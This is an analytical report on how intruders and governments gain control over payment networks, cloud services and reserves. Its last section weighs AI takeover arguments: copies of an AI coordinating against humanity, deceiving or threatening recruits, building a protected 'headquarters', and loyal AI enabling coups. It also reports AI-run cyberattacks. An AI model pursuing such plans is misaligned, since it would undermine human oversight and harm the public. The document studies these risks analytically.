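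Delta Air Lines took much longer to recover than its competitors. It cancelled more than 7,000 flights over five days, which affected 1.3 million passengers. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Delta sued CrowdStrike, which blamed the airline's own systems for the delay.

The need for manual repair prolonged the disruption but, as with machines encrypted by ransomware, would not have given an attacker any control.

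### SolarWinds, where the attackers wanted to stay

SolarWinds, a company in Texas, sells a program called Orion that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders broke into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and added a backdoor to the program. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds sent customers updates containing the backdoor. The updates had the company's genuine digital signature because the intruders had changed the program before SolarWinds signed it.

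SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed an altered version of its Orion software. The hidden code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then reported some details of the network it was on. The intruders chose which networks to enter. In February 2021 the White House said they had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. That is about 0.6% of 18,000, but the intruders had reached some of those victims by other routes, so the true rate for Orion was probably lower. SolarWinds later said that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 of its customers through Orion.

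The number was small partly because the intruders limited it. They had to explore each network, steal credentials and find the right mailboxes, and each additional victim increased the chance that someone would notice them. They could have entered many more networks if they had accepted a greater risk of discovery and had enough skilled people.

The hackers stayed hidden until December 2020. FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account for login codes. FireEye, Microsoft and others then took over the internet address that the hidden code reported to. The US government attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and imposed sanctions in April 2021.

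The intruders had read emails at the Treasury, Commerce and Justice Departments, and nobody could take back what they had learned, so copied information is easier to keep than money or a house. But there is no public evidence that they used their access to redirect payments or change what any agency did. By this report's definitions, the operation was theft, though it lasted about nine months.

### How concentrated computing is today

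Many organisations now rent their servers and software from cloud companies, which makes these companies hubs as well. Three of them received 61% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, while the next largest, Alibaba and Oracle, had 4% each. The top three's combined share rose from 61% in 2023 to 63% in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends*, so it is back to about its 2023 level. Meanwhile, quarterly spending has grown from $68 billion to $168 billion.

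A supplier's share of spending is only a rough measure of how much people depend on it. A company that spends heavily on renting chips to train AI models raises its supplier's share, but fewer people may notice if that supplier fails than if a small login service does.

The largest failures of the past two years show how far a single fault can spread:

| Outage | Cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 2025 | An error in the system that tells programs where to find a database service | 15 hours |
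| Cloudflare, November 2025 | An automatically generated file that was too large for the software reading it | Nearly 5 hours |
| Google, London, October 2026 | A fault in an underground power cable and backup equipment that did not switch on | About 6 hours |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | A software defect from July that appeared under heavy load | Almost 24 hours |

The Amazon fault was in one region, northern Virginia, but it affected more than 1,000 companies, and users sent over four million problem reports to the website Downdetector, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2025*. BetaNews' *2025's biggest internet outages and what caused them* gives a figure of over 3.3 million reports for Cloudflare, which many websites use to deliver pages and block attacks. Cloudflare's fault resembled CrowdStrike's because a routine file went to the entire network and crashed the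 programs that read it.

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) ranks the Microsoft outage first. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it left 450 million users without email. It lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (365Fanatic). Microsoft (2026) explains that maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from its Teams service had moved onto the rest, and demand in North America was at its peak. A defect then made servers stop responding. Their traffic moved to other servers, which failed in turn, until more than 80% were unresponsive at the worst point.

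Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that engineers could not simply go back to the previous version because the defect was several months old. They had to write a new update. The repair was still much quicker than CrowdStrike's because Microsoft could fix its own servers centrally and nobody had to visit 450 million users, but those users could only wait.

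The outage also caused physical harm by blocking chlorine alerts at a German theme park hotel, where 15 guests were injured, according to Okunytė (2026) in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*. It also affected Microsoft's own security software and the tool companies use to manage employees' devices, so some customers lost part of what they would need to respond to an attack.

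An enemy can also attack a cloud company's buildings. Drones struck several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, and Amazon's customers had to move their work elsewhere.

### What else the holder of a channel could do

Hans de Vries, chief operating officer of the EU's cybersecurity agency, called the CrowdStrike outage "an interesting lesson for the bad guys" because one mechanism had started everything, according to SC Media UK. The harm attackers could do with such a mechanism depends on which part of it they control.

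An attacker who could send only CrowdStrike's smaller files could stop machines, and could perhaps keep the sensor from detecting a particular attack or make it block harmless programs. CrowdStrike reports that the fault of 19 July let the sensor read the wrong memory but not write to it, so an attacker could not have used it to take over a computer. An attacker who could release a new version of the sensor could do much more, because that version could contain any program they liked. They could copy files, steal credentials or erase disks, as NotPetya did after it spread through a Ukrainian accounting program. Machines with erased disks would be much harder to restore than those of July 2024, whose disks were intact.

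In September 2024, the Russian security company Kaspersky harmlessly demonstrated how much control a security vendor can have over its customers' computers. It removed its antivirus program from the computers of about a million American customers and installed another company's product. The United States had banned Kaspersky from selling or updating its products there, partly because the Russian government could order it to misuse them, and Kaspersky made the switch before the ban on updates took effect. It had emailed customers about the change, but some were surprised to find a program they had never chosen.

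In July 2021, the criminal gang REvil used a related channel for extortion. It exploited flaws in a program made by Kaseya, which technology firms use to manage their clients' computers, and encrypted the systems of up to 1,500 businesses. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed about 800 shops because its tills did not work. REvil asked for $70 million for a key that would unlock everything. Kaseya obtained a key three weeks later and said it had not paid.

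An attacker who controls a supplier's channel can therefore get into thousands of organisations at once. Directing payments or decisions still takes different work at each one, but stopping machines takes almost no such work, because the same file does the same thing everywhere. This is probably why the widest uses of these channels have been disruptive.

### Staged release, signatures and supervision

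CrowdStrike now releases its smaller files in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them. If it had sent the faulty file to one machine in a thousand first, it could have stopped the release after a few thousand crashes.

Staged release works well against faults that appear immediately. It would not have exposed the SolarWinds code, which was designed to avoid notice. Microsoft's July defect also passed the company's tests, because the load tests had mostly used weaker machines, on which the problem was less severe. It then ran worldwide for more than three months.

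Releasing updates slowly also leaves customers exposed for longer to flaws that attackers may already know about. AI models have found thousands of such flaws in recent months, and companies are installing many more fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed this for the run of outages in November, which included a failure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations, Deutscher reports. Clayton's explanation is plausible, but the published causes only partly support it. The Microsoft defect arrived with an update, but an FAA contractor blamed the FAA failure on two incompatible types of router.

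Suppliers also sign their updates digitally. This stops outsiders from sending fake updates, but it doesn't protect customers if the supplier's own systems are compromised, as happened with SolarWinds.

Regulators have begun to supervise some suppliers directly. An EU law that has applied since January 2025 lets financial supervisors name technology companies as critical, inspect them and fine them if they do not cooperate. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CrowdStrike was not on the list, which is based mainly on how much banks and insurers rely on a supplier. American bank regulators can examine companies that provide services to banks, but there seems to be no equivalent for the suppliers of airlines and hospitals.

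## Cutting Russian banks off from Swift and freezing reserves

On 12 March 2022 Swift disconnected seven Russian banks on the European Union's orders. Two weeks earlier, the EU, the United States and their allies had barred their own institutions from dealing with Russia's central bank, leaving it unable to use about $300 billion of its reserves. Both measures were still in force in late 2026. The governments did not break into any computers, yet none of the intruders in the earlier cases kept control of anything as large for as long.

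### How a replacement for the telex became a weapon

Farrell and Newman argue that when companies build network hubs for efficiency, they unintentionally give the states with jurisdiction over those hubs the power to watch or exclude others. This contradicts the earlier view of many political scientists that global networks made coercion harder, because countries that depend on one another all lose when one of them cuts the ties. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence more broadly, as using one's position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

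Swift is Farrell and Newman's main example. In the early 1970s banks sent payment instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. The New York bank now called Citibank developed its own system, and its competitors worried about depending on it. In 1973 a group of European and American banks founded Swift, with headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. Twenty years later the European Commission treated it as a monopoly that had to admit more kinds of institution, so even more banks came to rely on it.

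Governments saw the value of Swift's records before they considered cutting any bank off. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for access, and Swift refused, comparing itself to a telephone company. After 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas that Swift could hardly resist, because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury searched the records for terrorist financing, and the programme stayed secret until newspapers revealed it in 2006. Some European politicians protested, but the EU came to accept the searches as long as the United States shared the results.

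### Who can give Swift orders

Swift is a cooperative under Belgian law. Around 2,400 financial institutions own it and elect its 25 directors. Belgium's central bank leads its oversight, which it shares with the central banks of the large Western economies and Japan. The Bank of Russia has belonged since 2012 to a wider forum that gives other central banks information about this oversight, but membership gave Russia no way to block the EU's order.

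Swift describes itself as neutral, with "no authority to make sanctions decisions". Swift (2014) acknowledged calls to disconnect Israel and Russia but left both connected. As a Belgian company, however, it has to obey EU regulations, so it disconnects a bank when the EU forbids messaging services to that bank.

### Why dollar payments fall under American law

The United States has a second source of power, the clearing of dollar payments between banks, which does not depend on Swift. Suppose a Turkish importer pays $2 million to a steel company in India. If the two companies' banks use different correspondent banks in New York, the money moves between the correspondents through CHIPS or Fedwire. Neither company has dealt with an American, but two banks under American law have made the payment.

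American authorities can therefore punish a foreign bank for sending a forbidden payment through New York. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. The United States can also threaten to close a foreign bank's dollar accounts over payments that never passed through New York, which lawyers call a secondary sanction. A bank that finances trade can rarely do without dollar accounts, so it will usually drop the client.

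### Iran, 2012 and 2018

Iran was the first country whose banks Swift disconnected because of sanctions. According to Swift's report for 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other institutions used the network. In January 2012 a private American campaign group wrote to Swift accusing it of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme, and within days a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on Swift. In March the EU banned messaging services for listed Iranian banks, including the central bank, and Swift cut them off. Swift's chief executive at the time called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented".

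Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013. The Swift ban was one cause, but the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States pressured other buyers. Iran's foreign minister made lifting sanctions a condition of the 2015 nuclear agreement, and many of the banned banks regained access to Swift in January 2016.

The second disconnection followed President Trump's decision in May 2018 to leave the Iran nuclear agreement and restore American sanctions. The EU kept to the agreement and no EU law required Swift to act, but Swift suspended some Iranian banks that November. It said it was acting in the interest of the stability of the wider financial system. Farrell and Newman attribute the decision to the threat of American sanctions.

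European governments tried to work around the American sanctions on Iran. The EU forbade its companies to comply, but the French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project anyway. The companies feared losing their American business more than a European penalty. Britain, France and Germany also set up a payment company called INSTEX to support trade with Iran. It completed a single transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023.

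A government that cuts another country off cannot control how that country reacts. The 2012 sanctions on Iran helped produce an agreement, but after those of 2018 Iran enriched uranium to much higher levels than before, and it later rebuilt much of its oil trade by selling to China.

### Which Russian banks lost their connection

European governments hesitated to use the same measure against Russia because they bought so much of its oil and gas. Before the ban, Rappler reported that several EU sources thought one unlikely. The EU compromised by choosing which banks to disconnect:

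| Date | Step | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2022 | Removed from Swift | VTB, Otkritie, Novikombank, Promsvyazbank, Rossiya, Sovcombank, VEB |
| 14 June 2022 | Removed from Swift | Sberbank, Credit Bank of Moscow, Russian Agricultural Bank |
| March 2025 | Removed from Swift | 13 more |
| July 2025 | Ban on all transactions | Those already removed, and 22 more |
| 23 November 2026 | Transaction ban proposed | About 60 more |

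The table leaves out some smaller rounds. Swift also disconnected three Belarusian banks in March 2022 (Swift 2022). The first seven Russian banks to be disconnected held about a quarter of the country's banking assets. Sberbank, the largest bank, stayed connected for three more months, and Gazprombank, which handled payments for gas, remained connected after that. Europe therefore kept paying Russia for energy through the network it had closed to other Russian banks.

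A bank cut off from Swift can still arrange payments by telephone or email, use another messaging system or ask a partner bank to pay on its behalf. The separate ban on transactions closes most of these routes inside the EU, because it forbids European companies to do any business with the bank.

In November 2026 the EU also froze the assets of nearly 50 Russian banks and financial institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets Russian banks, energy firms, offshore traders in new sanctions* (2026). A week later the European Commission proposed the last step in the table, which the member states still have to agree to. "All 60 banks will be removed from the SWIFT system," its president, Ursula von der Leyen, wrote, as quoted in Anadolu's *European Commission presents latest sanctions package against Russia* (2026). The EU was still finding banks to remove after almost five years,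 which suggests that it had left many connections open.

### The money at Euroclear

Russia had about $640 billion of reserves when it invaded Ukraine. About a fifth was gold, which it stores in its own vaults, and around a sixth was in Chinese yuan. Western governments could not freeze either. Much of the rest was bonds and deposits in Europe, the United States, Japan and other countries that joined the sanctions.

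The largest share of the frozen reserves is at Euroclear in Brussels, which keeps records of who owns securities and passes on the payments. When a bond belonging to Russia's central bank matures, the borrower repays Euroclear in cash. The sanctions forbid Euroclear from passing that cash on, so it piles up. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports that €202 billion of its bank's €241 billion balance sheet related to sanctioned Russian assets, most of them the central bank's.

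Euroclear earns interest on the cash. According to Interfax (2026), this came to €821 million in 2022, €4.4 billion in 2023, €6.9 billion in 2024 and €5 billion in 2025. Since 2024 the EU has taken most of the profit for Ukraine. By July 2026 Euroclear had paid about €6.6 billion, and it expected to pay another €1.4 billion that month. The large Western economies also lent Ukraine about $50 billion, to be repaid from this income.

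Taking the principal has been much harder. In 2025 the Commission proposed borrowing the cash from Euroclear and lending it to Ukraine, which would repay it only if Russia paid compensation for the war. Belgium objected because Euroclear would still owe the money to Russia. A court order to repay €200 billion would be more than 20 times Euroclear's core capital of about €9 billion, far more than it could absorb. In December EU leaders dropped the plan and instead raised €90 billion by borrowing jointly on the markets (Belga, *Interest income on frozen Russian assets at Euroclear falls*).

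The EU made its freeze on Russian reserves more durable in December 2025. Until then, it had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months, so a single government could have ended it. A new regulation keeps the money blocked until the EU decides otherwise, and it shields Euroclear from foreign judgments.

A Moscow court ordered Euroclear in May 2026 to pay Russia's central bank more than $250 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). Euroclear lost its appeal in July, but it does not recognise the court, and the ruling is not recognised under European law. Russia can probably enforce it only against property within its reach, such as the roughly €16 billion of Euroclear clients' assets in Russia. In September the central bank challenged the EU regulation that stops it recovering the money, according to *Russian Central Bank Challenges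 EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. In November it asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff to Euroclear's headquarters for documents, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026).

Seizing the assets is also under discussion again. *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure* (Blackburn, 2026) reports on a letter acknowledging that a solution must not put undue financial risk on any one country. *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?* (Euronews, 2026) describes a proposal to reassure Belgium by having an EU body hold the money.

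The EU has therefore kept Russia from using the money for nearly five years, but has gained only the interest on it. Even with courts, police and the cooperation of the institution holding the money, governments have found it difficult to take ownership of funds they have frozen.

### What happened to Russia's economy

The rouble fell from about 80 to the dollar before the invasion to about 120 in March 2022. The central bank raised its interest rate from 9.5% to 20%, limited transfers abroad and made exporters sell most of their foreign currency. By June the rouble was stronger than before the war.

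Most of the recovery came from oil and gas exports. Prices were high, Europe was still buying, and imports had collapsed, so in 2022 Russia earned about $230 billion more abroad than it spent. The freeze had cut off savings from earlier years, but export income kept arriving.

In its last forecast before the invasion, the International Monetary Fund expected Russian output to grow by 2.8% in 2022 and 2.1% in 2023. In April 2022 it expected output to fall by 8.5% that year. Output fell by about 1.4%, then grew by about 4% in each of the next two years. By the end of 2023, it was only about 2% below the level implied by the pre-invasion forecast. Some of this output was shells and tanks, which add to GDP but do not raise living standards.

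These totals cannot isolate the effect of removing banks from Swift, because export bans, company departures and the war came in the same months. Payment records are better evidence. Economists who studied individual accounts in T2, the euro area's large-payment system, found that the sanctions of 2014 and 2022 greatly reduced payments with the affected Russian banks. Removal from Swift had the largest effect of the measures they compared.

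Russia's trade moved to other countries and currencies. Its trade with China grew from about $147 billion in 2021 to $245 billion in 2024. The share of Russian export earnings in dollars, euros and other currencies of sanctioning countries fell from over 85% to under 20%, and roubles and yuan replaced them.

The new routes were vulnerable too. In December 2023 the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates began to delay or refuse Russian payments, including ordinary ones, because they wanted to keep their dollar accounts. Chinese banks did this without an order from a Chinese court, and in March 2024 Chinese exports to Russia were about 15% lower than a year earlier.

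Russian importers turned to intermediaries, who often charged several per cent of the purchase price. An average extra cost of 3% on all of Russia's goods imports, which were about $280 billion in 2024, would come to about $8.5 billion a year, or 0.4% of GDP. This rough calculation leaves out delays and purchases that never happened, but a country at war can probably bear a cost of that size.

### How good the substitutes are

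Russia had been preparing since 2014, when Visa and Mastercard briefly stopped serving some of its banks. It built its own system for processing card payments and required the foreign card companies to use it for purchases inside the country. When Visa and Mastercard left in March 2022, Russians' cards stopped working abroad but still worked in Russian shops.

International substitutes have done less well. Russia's messaging system, SPFS, had about 160 foreign users in 20 countries in early 2024. That June the EU banned EU banks outside Russia from connecting to it, and the United States later warned that joining could lead to sanctions. A hub's owner can therefore punish users of a rival hub if they still need the original one.

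China's CIPS, which clears payments in yuan, is more serious. It handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024, up more than 40% in a year. That is only about a twentieth of what CHIPS handles in dollars, and many CIPS participants send their instructions through Swift. Banque de France's *SWIFT, a key player at the heart of financial transactions*, written after the first disconnections, concluded that neither CIPS nor SPFS had Swift's global reach, which is probably still true. China also restricts the movement of yuan in and out of the country, which makes the currency less useful to hold.

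Russian companies also use cryptocurrency. A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the rouble, moved tens of billions of dollars in payments in its first year, and the EU banned transactions in it in October 2025. The package of November 2026 includes further measures against crypto networks.

### Weak measures or slow ones

In July 2022 Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and colleagues at Yale wrote that sanctions and company departures were "catastrophically crippling" Russia's economy. The economy grew over the next two years, which makes that judgement look wrong, at least about the speed. The historian Nicholas Mulder has argued that Russia's size, its commodity exports and the many countries that did not join the sanctions were always likely to weaken their effect. Russia was still fighting in late 2026.

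Those who think the sanctions are slowly damaging Russia's economy point to later figures. Inflation reached 9.5% in 2024, and the central bank held its interest rate at 21% from that October until June 2025. Growth slowed to about 1% in 2025. The liquid part of Russia's national wealth fund had fallen by more than half in dollar terms since the invasion. With the frozen reserves, Russia could have covered its deficits for years.

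I find the second view more convincing about the economy and the first about policy. The sanctions made the war more expensive, and the freeze probably mattered more as Russia's other savings ran down. But war spending alone would have caused some of the inflation, and there is little sign that the sanctions changed what the Russian government wanted.

### Access without jurisdiction

If an intruder in Swift's systems disconnected a large Turkish bank, the bank would phone Swift, whose staff would try to reconnect it. Its partners abroad would still hold its money and want its business, and they could check urgent payments by phone. The bank would probably be back within hours or days, or perhaps weeks if the intruder had damaged the systems as badly as the attackers damaged Ukraine's registers. VTB could not solve its problem by phone in March 2022, because Swift and the European banks were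 all under the same order.

The same applies to the reserves. An intruder might mark a central bank's account at Euroclear as blocked, but staff would ask which law required it. Releasing the Russian money by fraud would be no easier, because a €200 billion payment would attract attention immediately and any European bank that received it would have to freeze it again.

An outsider might do better by imitating the authority that imposes sanctions. The automatic screening that hindered the Bangladesh Bank thieves relies on lists of sanctioned names. Someone who added a company's name to the data that many banks use could get its payments stopped in dozens of countries at once. Each bank would have reason to be cautious, so the company might need days or weeks to clear its name. But anyone could check the entry against the government's published list, and a false entry for a large bank or a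 whole country would be caught within the first morning.

Monitoring payments, unlike blocking them, does not need anyone's cooperation. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the US National Security Agency monitored Swift traffic covertly as well as through the Treasury's subpoenas. Files that hackers published in 2017 suggested that the agency had also broken into EastNets, a Dubai company that connects banks to Swift. EastNets denied it. An intruder without legal power could plausibly read payment records for years if nobody noticed.

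The United States had no direct authority over Swift's decision in 2018 or over Chinese banks in 2024, so formal jurisdiction does not fully explain its power over them either. It could take away something they needed, and could do so again the next day. A remote attacker might also threaten banks repeatedly, but the banks could ask their own governments for protection, whereas hardly any government would help a bank defy the US Treasury.

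### Europe's own dependence

European governments have begun to worry that such measures could be used against them. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that a travel website had cancelled a hotel booking he had made in France. The court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German alternative.

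According to the ECB, international card companies, mainly Visa and Mastercard, handled 61% of card payments in the euro area in 2022, and 13 of the 20 countries had no national card network like the one Russia had built by then. In October 2025 the ECB decided to prepare a digital euro, a form of central bank money that people could spend by phone or card. It could be issued for the first time in 2029 if the EU passes the necessary law. A group of European banks is also expanding Wero, a phone payment service, and agreed in early 2026 to link it with similar services in Spain, Italy, Portugal and the Nordic countries.

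Cloud computing will be harder to move away from American suppliers. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that European companies had only about 15% of the European cloud market. France plans to replace American video-call software in its ministries by 2027, and the German state of Schleswig-Holstein has moved its officials' email off Microsoft, but those programs have close substitutes. A bank that has built its systems around one American cloud company's databases may need years to rebuild them elsewhere, and would have to keep paying that company in the meantime.

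## Whether the same limits would bind an AI system

Human intruders kept meeting the same kinds of obstacle: somebody became suspicious of a payment, a token issuer froze the coins, or a court had power over whoever held the money. Writers on AI disagree about whether such obstacles would stop an AI system with far more skilled labour than any gang.

### Overpowering, restraint and handover

In the 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could defeat humanity without bodies. Karnofsky assumes a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, though it need not be more intelligent than people, and that takes far more computing power to train than to run. On the estimates Karnofsky uses, the computing power that trained the first such system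 could then run several hundred million copies for about a year, equivalent to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more.

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that copies of an AI system work together against humanity, and leaves why they would do so to later posts. The copies could recruit people through promises, deception or threats, and have them rent servers and buy property in their own names. Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who could attack civilisation only through the internet, and thinks we should worry about both.

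In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that a more capable AI system need not be more powerful. They think safety depends largely on limits around the system, such as giving an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) only the access its task requires, monitoring it with other software, and stopping it automatically when something goes wrong. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising it.

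Other writers doubt that an AI system, or the people using it, would need to break in. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, note that anyone seizing a state has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some have refused. AI systems doing those jobs could be loyal to one leader, openly or in secret, leaving nobody to refuse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that nobody has to plan. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and taxes. If machines supply more of these, that dependence fades, even if each step seems reasonable to the people taking it.

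In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales asks whether people would lose power just because AI systems gained it. Bales distinguishes several kinds of loss, including losing the ability to build a decent life and losing influence over how civilisation develops. The most radical kinds would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and Bales considers the case for expecting them to do so speculative. Even if an AI system stole several billion dollars on its own, the theft would therefore be weak evidence for Karnofsky's conclusion.

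### Cheap labour for break-ins

The Russian spies who altered SolarWinds' software in 2020 could have entered 18,000 networks but explored only about a hundred, partly because each one required skilled labour. AI has since made that labour much cheaper.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers used the company's model Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work independently, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Only some of the attempted break-ins succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

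Ten months later, the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, according to *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026). Single operators handled dozens of victims at once and completed break-ins in two to three hours. One group, which included two undergraduates, attacked about 50 organisations. None of the break-ins relied on a new technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company chose notable cases, not typical ones, and that none of the break-ins involved its strongest models. The cases therefore probably understate what a well-equipped attacker could do.

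In November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish without anyone directing it (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Data the attackers left behind pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. The tools were fast but left obvious traces.

Suppose one operator runs 30 break-ins at a time and each takes three hours. Working continuously, that operator would need about 75 days to break into the networks of SolarWinds' 18,000 customers, while a hundred operators could do it in less than a day. But each extra network adds another chance of being noticed, so having more operators helps an attacker who wants to shut down many systems quickly more than one who wants to stay in them.

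An AI system would also have avoided some of the mistakes that cost the Bangladesh Bank thieves most of their money. A language model would probably not have misspelt "Foundation", for example. But it could not have signed for the cash in Manila. It could have hired people to do that, as the hackers did from abroad, but the police can arrest and question anyone an AI system hires.

### What investigators found in the crypto thefts

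North Korean groups committed two large thefts in April 2026. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reported, citing TRM Labs, that the attackers "appear to have used" AI to choose targets and design the attacks. TRM Labs was more cautious in its own analysis, writing that its analysts "have begun to speculate" about AI because the attacks had become so precise. The same analysis describes months of face-to-face meetings between people working for North Korea and employees of Drift, one of the victims. Chinese intermediaries handled almost all of the laundering of the money from the other theft.

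Experts also suspected AI in the Binance theft, but nobody had confirmed it when Constantin (2026) wrote *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's investigation, which found five months of deception. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the intruders had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. One of them was looking for a new job, and in September a recruiter from a fake company got in touch. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the colleague downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

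AI could do more of this work. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI recently disrupted a separate North Korean scheme that had stolen more than $400 million in 18 months through fake video meetings, some of which used AI-generated likenesses of well-known people in the industry. The FBI does not know whether the thieves used that scheme against Binance. A researcher cited in the article says TraderTraitor usually passes stolen funds straight to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage.

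AI may therefore have helped choose and deceive the victims, while people still turned the coins into money. A theft of this size in which no person met an employee, opened an account or bought the coins would be strong evidence for Karnofsky's view. If the models keep improving and police still find human brokers behind every large theft, that would be evidence against it. Either finding would take time to establish, because investigators can rarely tell how much of the work software did.

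### Weaknesses in cryptography

Almost every remote order depends on cryptography, the mathematics that lets a bank, an identity card or a bitcoin owner prove where a message came from. Anyone who could forge that proof could send such orders without stealing a credential.

In July 2026, a Claude model working with one researcher found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature method that experts had examined for two years. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and nobody was using it yet, so its designers could withdraw it.

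On 30 November, Anthropic published a new attack on some of the mathematical problems behind cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. The attack needs a quantum computer. A panel of cryptographers concluded that it does not break the current American standards, but expects the attack to improve (Cryptography Incident Review Group, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). Three other papers Anthropic published that day supported the security of some related systems, so the same models can also help defenders.

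Anthropic and OpenAI have also found weaknesses in cryptography that they have not published. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies said on 5 December that they had restricted access to their findings. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that American officials urged a faster move to newer methods that week because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

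A forged signature would give an attacker access but no authority over the institution that accepts it. A bank that learned of the problem could stop accepting electronic orders and confirm large payments by telephone, and a government could suspend the certificates on its identity cards, as Estonia did in 2017. Bitcoin would be much harder to protect, because nobody can suspend a key and the network accepts any valid signature. Its users would have to agree on new rules while thieves emptied their wallets.

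The danger depends on who finds a weakness first and whether they tell anyone. So far, most known finders have been companies that reported what they found. The best evidence that many limits can fail at once would be forged signatures in real payments before banks had changed their methods. If banks and software suppliers replace the weak methods before anyone exploits them, the episode will look more like HAWK.

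### Keeping a gain after discovery

Nearly all of the freezing after the Binance theft happened within five days. The Justice Department's total for frozen funds on 23 November, just over $2.9 billion, was barely higher than Binance's figure for 3 November. According to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026), the first major recovery, $28 million or about 0.4% of the loss, came only in early December, with help from the stablecoin issuer BitGo.

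An AI system could hold stolen bitcoin as the North Koreans do, by keeping the key secret. But it would have no territory, and the computers it ran on would be in some country and belong to somebody. This is why property matters so much in Karnofsky's argument. He imagines an "AI headquarters" that officially belongs to human allies and grows until governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. North Korea needed decades, an army and nuclear weapons to reach that position.

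Money could at least buy computing time. If renting an AI chip costs $3 an hour, an AI system with $2 billion could rent about 76,000 chips for a year. A cloud company would probably not rent that many to an unknown customer paying in bitcoin, so the system would need many smaller accounts in other people's names, and a provider could close any of them.

Stolen software is easier to keep than stolen money, as are stolen emails like those the SolarWinds intruders read. Nobody could take back a stolen AI model, though whoever had it would still need computers to run it. Criminals already want access to such models. Riley describes a group that targeted roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude. Anthropic said that every attempt failed.

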